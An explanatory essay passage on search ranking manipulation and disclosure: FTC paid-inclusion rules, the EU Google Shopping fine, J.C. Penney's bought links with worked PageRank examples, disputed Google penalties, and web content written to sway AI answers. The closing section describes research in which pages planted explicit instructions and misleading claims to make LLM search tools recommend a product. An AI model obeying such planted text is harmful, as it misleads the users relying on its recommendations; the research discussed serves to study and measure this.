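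Sullivan wrote to the FTC in 2012 partly because of these gaps. He asked the agency to reassert its own definition so that the country's largest search engine could not write a new one. He had found that search engines generally labelled paid placement well but handled paid inclusion poorly. A search for "dvd players" on Bing or Yahoo showed a shopping box without disclosing that some of the shops might have paid to be in it. The chief executive of Nextag, a shopping search engine, had just criticized Google's lack of transparency in the Wall Street Journal, but Nextag did not appear to disclose its own paid inclusion.

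The FTC staff's 2013 letters were stricter than the 2002 rule. The staff wrote that including or ranking a result "in whole or in part based on payment" is a form of advertising, which users should be able to distinguish easily from natural results. According to eWeek, they also applied this to specialised results for shopping or local businesses. Read literally, this means that paid inclusion is no longer a milder category and counts as advertising even when payment does not affect the ranking. In practice the change was smaller. Mary Engle of the FTC told Search Engine Land that a service consisting entirely of paid listings need not mark each one, as long as consumers could tell that all of them were paid for. A "little tiny word 'ad'" on the page would not be enough. The staff gave detailed advice on shading and borders but none on how to explain paid inclusion better.

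### The European case: preference without payment

In his letter, Sullivan also pointed out that the FTC's guidelines did not cover search engines that promote their own content. The FTC's attorneys had told him informally in 2002 that search engines should disclose favouritism of any kind. European regulators dealt with this self-promotion under competition law.

On 27 June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2,424,495,000 for favouring its own comparison shopping service, which lets people compare products and prices from many online shops. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.42 billion for abusing dominance as search engine* (2017) explains that Google showed its own service at or near the top of the results, in boxes with pictures. Rival services appeared as ordinary links, and Google's ranking algorithms included criteria that pushed them down. Google introduced at least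 two such algorithms, in 2004 and 2011, according to the Commission's factsheet, which BornCity's *EU Antitrust Commission fines Google €2.42 billion* reproduces. Google did not apply these algorithms to its own service. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on page four of the results.

The ten links on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the first link on page two received about 1%. These figures alone do not show that position affects clicks, because better results come first anyway. The Commission therefore also cited evidence that moving the top result down to third place cut its clicks by about half.

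Visits to Google's service grew 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany after the conduct began in each country. Part of that growth probably reflects a low starting point, since an internal Google document from 2006 had concluded that "Froogle simply doesn't work". But the Commission also found sudden drops in traffic to certain rival sites, of 85% in the UK, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France, and reported that no other factor could explain them.

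The Commission objected to Google demoting rivals while exempting its own service, not to demotion as such. It ordered Google to use the same processes and methods to position and display rivals' services and its own. Google planned to extend paid listings beyond the US in 2013, so merchants were probably paying to appear inside the box for part of the period. But the case concerned the position of the box, which Google gave only to its own service.

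The General Court of the European Union upheld the fine in 2021 but annulled one part of the decision, because the Commission had not proved even potential harm to competition in general search, as opposed to comparison shopping. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 10 September 2024, on fairly narrow grounds. It held that a dominant company does not, as a general rule, break the law by treating its own products better than its competitors', but that Google's conduct was discriminatory given the features of this market and the circumstances of the case (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). Google told Euronews (2024) that the judgment related to "a very specific set of facts", and that the changes it made in 2017 had since brought billions of clicks to more than 800 comparison services.

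### Results that never appear

A label would not have settled the European case. From the word "Sponsored" above Google's box, a shopper could learn that the merchants in it had paid, but not that a rival comparison service was on page four. Similarly, even if every product in Google Shopping after October 2012 was accurately labeled, a shopper would not know which shops had declined to pay or whether one of them sold the same tent for less.

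Sinclair also noted that users who miss the most relevant results cannot complain, because they do not know they missed them. Trademark owners have a reason to police searches for their own names, but nobody has the same incentive for a generic phrase. A shop or a rival service can notice that it is missing from the results, but proving the cause takes much more evidence. The Commission drew on Google's internal documents, traffic data and the results of about 1.7 billion search queries.

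The same omission in a RAG system can change the answer without changing any document's score. Suppose the operator in the earlier tent example charges for inclusion, and the forum with the thread about leaking Alders does not pay. The weights of the glowing review and the ten-tent comparison rise in proportion, to 0.625 and 0.375, and the chance that the model recommends the Alder rises from 56% to 67.5%. Even if the operator labeled both documents correctly, the shopper would have no hint that anyone had written about the leaks.

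## J.C. Penney's bought links: how hidden manipulation of organic rankings was detected

A search engine that sells paid inclusion knows which pages were paid for, but it usually doesn't know when a site owner pays other websites for links, which can raise the site's organic ranking just as effectively. In a 2011 case, Google missed thousands of links to the American department store J.C. Penney until a newspaper pointed them out.

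### Why links had a price

Brin and Page built Google's prototype on an idea from academic publishing, where a paper that many others cite is probably important. Brin and Page treated a link as a citation and gave more weight to links from pages that were themselves well cited. Their measure, PageRank, gives page A this score:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links going out of page T. The constant d is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, in equal shares, to the pages it links to. Brin and Page described this as the behaviour of a "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. The surfer visits pages with a high PageRank most often.

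An invented web of four pages shows what a bought link does. Two pages belong to the makers of rival tents, the Alder and the Birch, and the other two belong to a hiking magazine and a hiking forum. Both tent makers link to the magazine and the forum, which link only to the Birch maker's page. The Alder's maker then buys a link from the magazine, and later another from the forum.

| Page | Before | One bought link | Two bought links |
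| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 0.15 | 0.575 | 1.00 |
| Birch | 1.85 | 1.425 | 1.00 |
| Magazine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Forum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first nobody links to the Alder, so it has the minimum score, 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The Birch gets everything the magazine and forum pass on, which gives 0.15 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 1.85. Once the magazine links to both tents, it splits its contribution between them, and the Alder rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × ½ = 0.575. The second link brings the two tents level. The Alder's score has grown almost sevenfold and the Birch's has fallen by nearly half, although neither tent has changed. (The scores in this version of the formula average 1. Brin and Page wrote that they sum to 1, which would require dividing the first term by the number of pages.)

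Google also treated a link's words as a description of the page it pointed to, because Brin and Page thought these words were often more accurate than the page's own text. A link reading "evening dresses" could therefore help a shop rank for that phrase, and whoever bought the link could choose the phrase.

Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, described links as "editorial votes given by choice" in *Text links and PageRank*, and argued that selling them made it harder for search engines to return relevant results. Google (2007) gave the example of people paid to write about a brain tumour treatment they had not heard of before. Some had not done basic research or even checked their spelling. Google also objected that bought links favoured the websites "with the biggest pocketbooks". It did not object to links bought purely to attract visitors, as long as they did not affect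 ranking.

### The New York Times investigation

In the months around Christmas 2010, J.C. Penney ranked at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs", "skinny jeans" and "furniture". For "Samsonite carry on luggage" it ranked above Samsonite's own website. David Segal, a reporter at the New York Times, asked Doug Pierce of Blue Fountain Media, a New York web marketing firm, to find out why.

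Pierce found 2,015 pages that linked to Penney's dress page from phrases such as "evening dresses", "little black dress" and "cocktail dress". Most of the pages had nothing to do with clothes. They included pages on sites about dogs, snoring and diamond drills, whose owners had little apparent reason to link to a dress page unless they were paid.

Segal showed Google the evidence before the article came out in February 2011. Cutts confirmed that the links broke Google's rules, and on the evening of 9 February Google began a manual action, a penalty its staff impose for breaking the spam rules. Within about two hours Penney dropped from first to 71st for the Samsonite search and from first to 68th for "living room furniture". The Times reported that Penney's average position across 59 search terms fell from 1.3 on 1 February to 4 on 8 February and 52 on 10 February. The first fall came before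 the manual action, while Google was changing its algorithm.

Cutts told Segal that Google had found violations involving Penney's site three times before, most recently in November 2010, and had lowered its rankings each time. But Google had not checked again for violations, and it missed the new links for three or four months. Penney was also a large Google advertiser, though Cutts denied that this had earned it any leniency.

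Penney said it had not authorised the links or known about them. It fired SearchDex, its search marketing firm, and promised to work on getting the links removed. An outsider can't easily test Penney's denial, because anyone can link to a site without its owner's permission and an agency can buy links without telling its client. Whoever paid for the links, the money went to third parties, not to Google. Google could not have used an advertisement label to tell shoppers about the payment, because it had sold nothing and did not know about the links until Segal called.

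The penalty lasted 90 days. Search Engine Land's *90 Days Later, J.C. Penney Regains Its Google Rankings* reports that a firm tracking more than 2,000 keywords related to Penney found the store in the top ten for 24 of them on 10 May and for 899 soon afterwards. Penney was back on the first page for "skinny jeans" and the Samsonite search, but was still outside the top 50 for "furniture". Penney was changing its web addresses at the time, but the restored results still showed the old ones, which suggested that Google had lifted a penalty, not that its crawler had reassessed the site. Search Engine Land's *Google’s Matt Cutts Riffs On J.C. Penney, Panda Update* reports that Cutts later confirmed the 90 days and said Google had received a valid reconsideration request.

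The penalty doesn't seem to have hurt Penney much. Search Engine Watch's *JCPenney's Google Penalty Up, So Are Profits* reported online sales of $376 million, up 6.6% on the same period of 2010. Penney had said that only 7% of its online traffic came from organic search results. Sales might still have grown faster without the penalty. CNNMoney's *Why Google threw Overstock in the penalty box* (2011) reported that Overstock, an online retailer that Google penalised for about two months in the same year, blamed its penalty for a 5% fall in revenue. But Penney was demoted in the spring, after its high rankings had already brought in sales during the Christmas shopping season.

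### Patterns, tip-offs and penalties

Pierce's evidence was essentially that many links had sales phrases as their text but appeared on pages about something else. Software can look for such patterns across the whole web. *Extending the BEND Framework to Webgraphs* (2025), a recent example from outside commerce, applied several measures of link structure to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites. One measure identified clusters in which nearly all the sites linked to one another. Another identified a cluster whose members received links from many of the same outside sites, which were also of lower quality than those linking to other clusters.

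Patterns are only indirect evidence of payment, however. A group of local newspapers with one owner may also link to each other heavily, and a careful buyer can choose relevant sites, vary the wording and add links slowly. Google keeps its exact signals secret so spammers can't design around them, but this also means outsiders can't check how often it accuses the wrong site.

In 2007 Google also asked the public to report paid links. Cutts explained in *How to report paid links* that a report could be as short as the name of a site selling links and a page that showed it. Google wanted the reports partly to test new detection techniques. That June it added an official form, which it announced in *More ways for you to give us input* (2007). By December it had received thousands of reports and was using them to train new algorithms.

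A rival has a good reason to look for bought links and may know the market better than Google does. It also has a reason to make false accusations, and it will mostly report sites that compete with it. Journalists have less of a stake in the rankings, but few newspapers will hire an expert to investigate a little-known shop. The Penney case involved a famous company and very odd search results. The same scheme on behalf of a small tent maker would probably not have made the news.

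Reports and patterns can both lead to a manual action. Staff can consider context that software misses, and a site owner who fixes the problem can ask for reconsideration. Some penalised companies have instead gone to court or complained to regulators. However, people can create links faster than staff can review them, and Penney's history suggests that a penalty does not always stop the conduct. Google also acted against sites that sold links. In 2007 it lowered the PageRank that its browser toolbar displayed for some of them, and warned that such sites could lose its trust.

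### Penguin and SpamBrain

In April 2012 Google released an algorithm change, later known as Penguin, that lowered the rankings of sites it believed were breaking its spam rules. Cutts, writing for Google (2012), estimated that a regular user might notice the effect on about 3.1% of English queries. The figure for Polish was 5%, because the change had more effect in languages with more spam. One of his examples was a page where software had reworded the text until it made no sense, and the outgoing links were unrelated to the text. He wrote that most affected sites were less blatant and that recognising them might take deep analysis or expertise.

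Penguin could penalise many more sites than Google's staff could review by hand. But at first it affected the ranking of an entire site, and an owner who removed bad links had to wait for Google to refresh Penguin's data. That was hard on owners who had inherited the links from a previous agency or had never asked for them. A rival might also try to harm a site by planting bad links to it.

Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) announced that Penguin's data would update continuously as Google recrawled pages, and that Penguin would devalue spam instead of demoting the whole site. According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*, Google told the trade press that the new version worked at a finer level than whole sites but was not limited to individual pages.

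In the four-page example, devaluing the two bought links would return the Alder to 0.15 and the Birch to 1.85. The Alder's maker would lose only the money it spent on the links. Devaluing is fairer to the innocent but a weaker deterrent, since a buyer who expects some links to escape detection may buy more. Google also kept manual actions, which give a buyer more to lose.

In December 2022, Google began using SpamBrain, a machine-learning system for preventing spam, against bought links. It had launched the system in 2018 and described it in its report on 2021 (Google, 2022). Google (2022) said that SpamBrain could detect both sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on, and that Google would cancel the ranking credit from those links.

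The following spring Google (2023) reported that SpamBrain had found 50 times more link spam sites than the previous link spam update, and that more than 99% of visits from its search engine were free of spam. The 50-fold rise in detections could reflect better detection, more spam or both, and it does not show how many sites SpamBrain missed. The 99% figure depends on Google's own judgement of what counts as spam. Many of the visits presumably go to well-known sites that people search for by name, so the spam-free share could be much lower for a search such as "best budget tent".

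Google still updates these systems often. The June 2026 spam update was the second of the year (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*), and two more followed in August and September. The March update took 19.5 hours to roll out, and the September one took nearly 14 days (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). The updates are supposed to affect only sites that spam, but Schwartz warned that other sites could be affected too (2026, *Google August 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*).

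### Labels for the ranking system

Google also asks site owners to mark paid links in the page's code, where the ranking system can read the mark but ordinary visitors will not see it. Google introduced the first such mark, nofollow, in 2005 to combat spam in blog comments and soon recommended it for paid links as well. For example, a site that sells a link to a tent shop adds rel="nofollow" to the link's code. Visitors can still click the link, but it does not pass on ranking credit.

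In September 2019, Google introduced two marks more specific than nofollow, "sponsored" for advertisements and other compensated links and "ugc" for links in comments and other user-generated content (Google, 2019). Google accepts either nofollow or sponsored for a paid link but prefers sponsored. It also stopped promising to ignore marked links completely. It now treats the marks as hints, partly because looking at all links helps it understand unnatural patterns, but it said it would generally continue to leave marked links out of ranking.

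Under Google's current spam policies, payment for a link includes money, goods, services, and free products sent in exchange for a review with a link. Google accepts that buying links is a normal part of the web's economy and allows it if the links carry one of the two marks. A magazine that runs a sponsored article about the Alder can therefore comply by marking the article's links, even if readers cannot tell that the article is sponsored.

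The marks let ranking software tell paid links from organic ones, which the FTC's shading and borders were never meant to do. But the seller has to add the mark, and the mark removes the ranking benefit that a buyer like the one behind Penney's links is paying for. Honest advertisers have little reason to object, but a buyer who wants rank will insist on an unmarked link. Because the marks alone would mostly identify people who were not trying to cheat, Google still needs to detect and penalise unmarked paid links.

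### How much manipulation still works

There seems to be no good public estimate of how many bought links still raise a site's ranking. Researchers can see a link but usually not the payment behind it. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) says link spam is probably the most common prohibited SEO tactic, but most of the recent evidence on whether such tactics work is about other tactics or several tactics combined.

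*A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff and Wiegmann, 2024) is the most direct study of shopping results. The team collected results for 7,392 product review queries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They repeated the searches every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*. Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimised, carried more affiliate links (which earn the publisher a commission on sales) and showed signs of lower text quality. Most of the reviews in the search results used affiliate marketing, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did.

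An affiliate link does not prove that a page is spam, since careful reviewers may also earn commissions. Changes in the results over time are better evidence of manipulation. The researchers quoted in Slashdot's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* repeatedly saw review spam enter and leave the results as search engines and SEO specialists responded to each other. By their account, Google's updates work for a limited time, and once one stops working, shoppers may get spam until the next. Product reviews are among the most profitable targets for manipulation, so the findings may not apply to search in general.

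*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examined a different set of searches and found that three core updates and two spam updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites returned. But only about 36% of the pages returned in October 2023 were still returned for the same queries in March 2024. Quality may also have improved for particular groups of queries without much change in the average.

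Some manipulators hack other sites instead of paying them for links. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) cites preliminary observations that attackers compromised more than 2,500 Indonesian websites in four months to promote illegal gambling, including those of government agencies and schools. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups* (Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who put pages on hacked sites to attract searchers and then sent them to fake shops. A hacked government site may have years of genuine links, which makes it more useful to a spammer than a new site built for the purpose.

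In a related trick, attackers get a reputable site to display their text, for example by putting it into the address of the site's own search page, so that search engines index it. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) found 6.9 million such promotional texts on Google in November 2022 and 5.1 million a year later. Over the same period the number on Bing fell from 458,710 to 672, so a search engine can apparently remove most of this material. On Google, the number of distinct contact details in the texts rose from 20,224 to 31,981, which suggests that more sellers used the method even as the number of texts fell. These figures count indexed texts, many of which searchers may never have seen.

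Outsiders may also be finding it harder to monitor the results. The firm that recorded Penney's recovery tracked thousands of rankings, and Google's spam policies now prohibit automated queries for rank checking without permission. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has been serving suspected rank trackers altered results pages, with social media and forum sites in place of the tracked ones. One tracker put the share of affected pages at 8%, and the SEO software company Ahrefs put it at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Google has legitimate reasons to limit automated traffic, which uses its resources. But an outsider repeating Pierce's investigation now has to consider whether the rankings collected are those ordinary users saw.

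## Disputed penalties: SearchKing, e-ventures and Google's site reputation policy

Google could easily defend its penalty against J.C. Penney because a newspaper had published the evidence, but usually only Google has the evidence. Google writes the spam rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals, and it also sells advertising to many of the companies it judges. Some penalised sites have asked courts and regulators to review its decisions. American courts have mostly refused, on the grounds that a ranking is protected speech. The European Commission has had more success, and in 2026 Google changed how it enforces one of its policies in Europe.

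### SearchKing's lowered score

SearchKing was a web hosting and advertising company in Oklahoma City. Through its PR Ad Network, it placed clients' advertisements and links on other people's highly ranked sites and set its prices using Google's PageRank scores. It openly sold much the same kind of link placement that somebody later bought for Penney.

SearchKing sued Google in 2002 for tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting another company's contracts) after Google lowered the PageRank of SearchKing's own sites. SearchKing argued that Google had done so because its advertising network competed with Google's own advertising sales (Wong, 2003, *Google's PageRanks protected by freedom of speech*). Google admitted lowering the scores on purpose but said that SearchKing's business undermined the integrity of PageRank.

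In January 2003 the federal court in Oklahoma refused to order Google to restore the scores. Samson's summary, *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, gives the reasoning:

1. A PageRank expresses a view of how significant a page is for a query. Each search engine has its own method of deciding this, so the view is inherently subjective.
2. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects such an opinion unless it is provably false.
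3. Protected speech cannot be the wrongful act that tortious interference requires.

The court added that Google "owes no duty to rank, or refrain from ranking" any website, and that SearchKing's losses were too speculative. Judge Vicki Miles-LaGrange dismissed the whole case that May, according to Geek News Central's *Judge dismisses suit against Google* (2003). Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* reports that SearchKing had regained its PageRank in November 2002 but continued the suit "as a matter of principle".

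The second step seems the most open to challenge. Google had conceded that the score was lower than its normal algorithm would have produced. If a PageRank reports what the formula produced, the lowered score was false. The court instead read it as Google's view of the page, which Google was free to change. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* found it interesting that the court called rankings opinions when software generates them and they need not reflect any person's judgement. That objection is weaker for SearchKing's lowered score, because people at Google had decided on it, but their decision could also have had a commercial motive, as SearchKing alleged.

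Google used the same defence against KinderStart, a website for parents of young children that sued in 2006 over its ranking. Google's lawyers argued that KinderStart wanted the court to "second-guess Google's search rankings", according to BetaNews' *Google PageRank Lawsuit Dismissed a Second Time* (2007). KinderStart's complaint, quoted in the court's *Order (1) Granting Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2006), cited a page on Google's website where Google promised "no human involvement or manipulation of results". Google was therefore telling users that its results were free of human judgement while arguing in court that they were an exercise of it. Both claims can be partly true, because people design the algorithm, but the promise is hard to reconcile with what Google had admitted about SearchKing.

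### e-ventures and the customer list

e-ventures Worldwide was a Florida online publisher that sold SEO. In September 2014 Google removed 231 of its websites from the search results as "pure spam", by e-ventures' account, and the total later reached 365. Google also rejected new sites because of their connection to the company. e-ventures sued for unfair competition, deceptive trade practices, tortious interference and defamation.

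In May 2016 Judge John Steele let most of the case go ahead. Google had relied partly on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for removing, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. e-ventures alleged bad faith, and at this stage a judge must accept the plaintiff's version of the facts.

Google's other defence was the First Amendment. Steele agreed that rankings were opinions but distinguished them from the decision to remove a site, as Blackman (2016) notes in *Federal Court Holds Google’s Decision to Remove Site From Listing is Not…*. If Google had said that e-ventures' sites broke its policies when they did not, it would have made a false statement of fact. Steele also held that e-ventures had plausibly alleged an anti-competitive motive, which took the dispute outside editorial judgement.

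The law professor Eric Goldman thought this mixed up several First Amendment ideas. In *Google Must Answer Lawsuit For Manually Removing Websites From Its Search Index* (2016), he also warned that if Google could not freely remove what it considered spam, it might face a lawsuit after almost any change to its index, because every change creates losers.

By February 2017 a different judge, Paul Magnuson, had evidence from both sides. His order for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *e-ventures Worldwide, LLC v. Google, Inc* (2017), describes suspicious timing. In August 2014 Google had only demoted some of the sites. In September Google received a copy of e-ventures' customer list in an anonymous email and decided the same day to remove every site. e-ventures argued that Google was worried about its revenue, presumably because companies that rank well without paying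 need fewer advertisements.

However, the evidence of spam was strong. A Google analyst had looked at more than 350 sites and documented the violations. e-ventures' own consultant had told it that its sites were "way out of bounds". While trying to get back into the index, e-ventures had admitted that one site contained 18,000 articles, 46,000 press releases and more than 28,000 job listings copied from elsewhere. Google restored 50 of the sites within about two months.

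Magnuson thought the timing raised a genuine question about Google's good faith, so he refused to grant immunity under Section 230. Google still won under the First Amendment. One reason was that Google had made no public statement about the removal, and a statement that the sites broke its guidelines would have been true. Magnuson also gave a broader reason, comparing Google to a newspaper editor who decides which articles to print and which to put on the front page. The First Amendment protects such decisions "whether they are fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism". This made Google's motive irrelevant, so no jury considered it.

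### How far the newspaper comparison goes

The best argument for the comparison is that a court ordering Google to restore a site would be telling it what to recommend. Somebody would then have to decide how high the site belonged, and there is no correct ranking for a judge to enforce. Spammers could also use lawsuits to delay penalties or to learn how Google detects spam.

One objection to comparing Google with a newspaper is that readers expect editors to have opinions, whereas the FTC's staff assumed in 2002 that searchers expect results ranked by relevance, an expectation Google had encouraged. A rejected writer can also find another newspaper more easily than a website can find another search engine of Google's size. These differences seem a reasonable argument for giving Google some duty to explain removals, but a weaker one for letting courts set rankings.

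Above the Law's *Court says Google has a First Amendment right to delist competitors* (2017) cites Goldman in arguing that this area of law should already be settled. The rulings agree, but they came from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them. They address whether a site can force a search engine to list it or rank it higher. Neither SearchKing nor e-ventures accused Google of secretly taking money to promote someone else, so the rulings don't establish that a search engine may hide such a payment.

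### Newspapers and their voucher pages

Publishers had a more sympathetic case than a link broker or a company with 18,000 copied articles. Google ranks pages using signals about the whole site as well as the individual page, on the theory that a new page on a good site is probably good too. All else being equal, the same text therefore ranks higher on a respected newspaper's site than on an unknown one, so outside companies arranged for newspapers to host their voucher codes, product comparisons and casino reviews.

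Google announced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and began enforcing it in the US that May. It defined the practice as publishing third-party pages to exploit the host site's ranking signals. One of its examples was a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish the lender's content. Microsoft's Bing team had written in 2019 that the practice was "not much different from buying links".

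Some publishers could reply that they were involved in producing the pages, through licensing deals, part-ownership or white-label services (products made by one company and offered under another's name). Google rejected this defence in November 2024, when *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) stated that "no amount of first-party involvement" changed the third-party nature of the content or made the tactic fair. Google still allowed freelance work and properly marked affiliate links. The test was whether a publisher hosted the content to exploit its own ranking, and Google said it would not simply accept a site's account of how the content was produced.

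The policy reached continental Europe in January 2025. An Italian observer reported that nearly all the white-label projects in Italy had vanished from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). A week later the same happened in Germany, where news websites had filled the results for voucher codes. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) shows the change for discount codes at Zalando, an online clothes shop.

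The publishers objected that sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships are ordinary ways for a news organisation to make money. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual action could remove one of these from search almost overnight. The German media company ActMeraki and several European press organisations complained, according to Pulse-Z's *A Clash over Fair Visibility*.

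Google defended the policy most fully to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which had raised the publishers' lost traffic and revenue in a consultation on fair ranking. In *Annex 1* (2026), Google says it received over 1,000 user complaints about the practice before it introduced the policy. It quotes a co-founder of The Savings Group, a marketing company, who said that the business helped publishers "generate passive income by essentially leveraging the domain authority they already had". Google argues that a publisher loses money under the policy only because it had been selling a ranking that the content had not earned, and that the publisher can still show the same content to its own readers.

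That quotation is strong evidence that at least some of these deals were about ranking. Google's evidence of a benefit to searchers is weaker. Google chose the examples, such as HouseFresh, a product review site whose traffic recovered after enforcement began. A site's traffic can recover for other reasons, and a newspaper's voucher page might be better than the independent ones if its staff check the codes. A shop that can no longer reach customers through a newspaper may buy advertisements from Google instead, and publishers can't tell whether the prospect of those sales influenced anyone at Google.

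### The European Commission's case

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. Google Search has had to comply since 7 March 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). One duty is to give publishers access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions. A platform that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

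On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened proceedings on whether the site reputation policy met this standard. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) reports that the Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Google called the investigation misguided. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, it said that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. By Google's account, the German court had judged the policy on its merits, which the American courts had declined to do with Google's rankings.

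Google nevertheless offered changes in the spring of 2026 and announced them on 28 August. Since 30 August, its manual actions under the policy have not affected results for searchers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site in its systems, so that the section ranks independently over time (Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026)). The same page can therefore rank well in the EEA and badly elsewhere. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026) notes that no earlier Google spam policy had varied with the searcher's location.

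Invented scores illustrate how separation differs from demotion. Suppose a page of tent vouchers would score 40 on its own merits and gains 30 from the newspaper that hosts it. Its total of 70 puts it above an independent voucher site that scores 55. Separation returns the page to 40, below the independent site but above a poor page that scores 25. Demotion could push it below the poor page too. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, suggests that the two remedies may often have the same result. Separation fits Google's stated aim of ranking content on its merits better than demotion does, but it is a weaker deterrent, much like Google's decision to devalue bought links instead of demoting the sites that bought them. Separation also isn't automatic, and Google has not said how long it takes.

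The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said that the Commission would monitor how Google applied the new one, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). "Repeal" overstates it, since Google still reviews European publishers' pages and can still take away the advantage they get from the host. As of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have fined Google over the policy or formally closed the proceedings. (In a separate DMA decision that July, it found that Google favoured its own services in search rankings.)

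The policy's new wording, which applies worldwide, may matter more to publishers outside Europe. Google now says that its reviewers look at whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the content to count as fully integrated with the main site. They consider the content's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. This largely restores the defence that Google ruled out in 2024. In one of Google's new examples, a publisher runs a voucher section with a specialist partner. Google says it is unlikely to act if the publisher helps choose the offers, links to them from its articles, discloses that they are commercial and handles complaints.

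### Notice, reasons and appeal

A site that receives a manual action gets a message in Search Console, Google's service for site owners. For the site reputation policy, the message lists patterns of affected pages. The owner can fix the problem or dispute the finding by sending Google a reconsideration request. Google has also promised to answer sites in the EEA quickly and explain its reasoning in more detail. Eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation, but Google did not say in its announcement who would mediate, which sites were eligible, or whether it would have to accept the outcome.

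Detailed reasons for each penalty could reveal the signals that Google keeps secret from spammers, but a reviewer can check a penalty without publishing the ranking formula. In the e-ventures case, the analyst's records, the consultant's warning and e-ventures' own admissions were enough for Magnuson to conclude that the sites had broken the guidelines.

A better explanation would not have settled Google's motive in that case. Google had told e-ventures privately how its sites broke the guidelines, and the explanation was accurate, but it could have been accurate even if Google had acted because of the customer list. To tell enforcement from commercial exclusion, a reviewer would need to see internal records of who made the decision and what they knew, and check whether Google treated similar sites the same way. A website owner can't do any of this without a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation.

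The appeals also help only the sites that Google penalises. The founder of Coupons4u, an independent German voucher site, complained in 2019 about losing visitors to the voucher pages of media brands. Such a site can report those pages as spam, but if Google takes no action, the site has no decision to appeal.

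## Web content written to influence AI answers

A page written for an AI assistant may need no human readers, because the assistant can read it and pass on its advice, whereas a newspaper's voucher page earns money only if somebody clicks on it. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) developed around this possibility, much as SEO developed around ranked lists, and similarly ranges from useful editing to fraud.

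Many edits are harder to judge than accurate measurements or fake comparisons. Rewriting the Alder's product page in a more confident tone, for example, does little for shoppers but may still influence the model's answer in its favor. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a more confident sentence as a change in the page's surface form, and also as a change in its information if the sentence makes a stronger factual claim. Those stronger claims seem a reasonable place to start looking for deception.

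It will be harder for software to tell optimisation from manipulation. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that the two differ in intent, not mechanism, and an AI system can read only the text. Hidden payment adds another difficulty because a secretly sponsored review can mislead readers about its independence even if every fact in it is correct.

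### Two hurdles

A page can affect an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then favours it over the other retrieved pages. Even text that would persuade any model has no effect if the system never retrieves the page. If a system retrieves the Alder's page for 10% of questions about tents, and the model recommends the Alder in 40% of those cases, the page leads to a recommendation for 4% of the questions. Doubling either rate would raise that to 8%.

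The early experiments mostly concerned the second hurdle. Aggarwal and colleagues added statistics, quotations and citations to sources, which raised their visibility in answers by up to about 40%. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, altered web pages more aggressively, some with explicit instructions to the model and others with misleading claims alone. They tested the live search engines Bing and Perplexity, and in one test the altered content made a camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended. However, they controlled all the manipulated pages, and their attack started once the model had the text. They noted that a real attacker would also need ordinary SEO to get the text to the model.

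An assistant can cite a source without recommending the product it discusses. For example, it might cite the forum thread about leaking Alders as a reason to avoid the tent. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent endorses manipulated content to the user, not just whether it cites that content.

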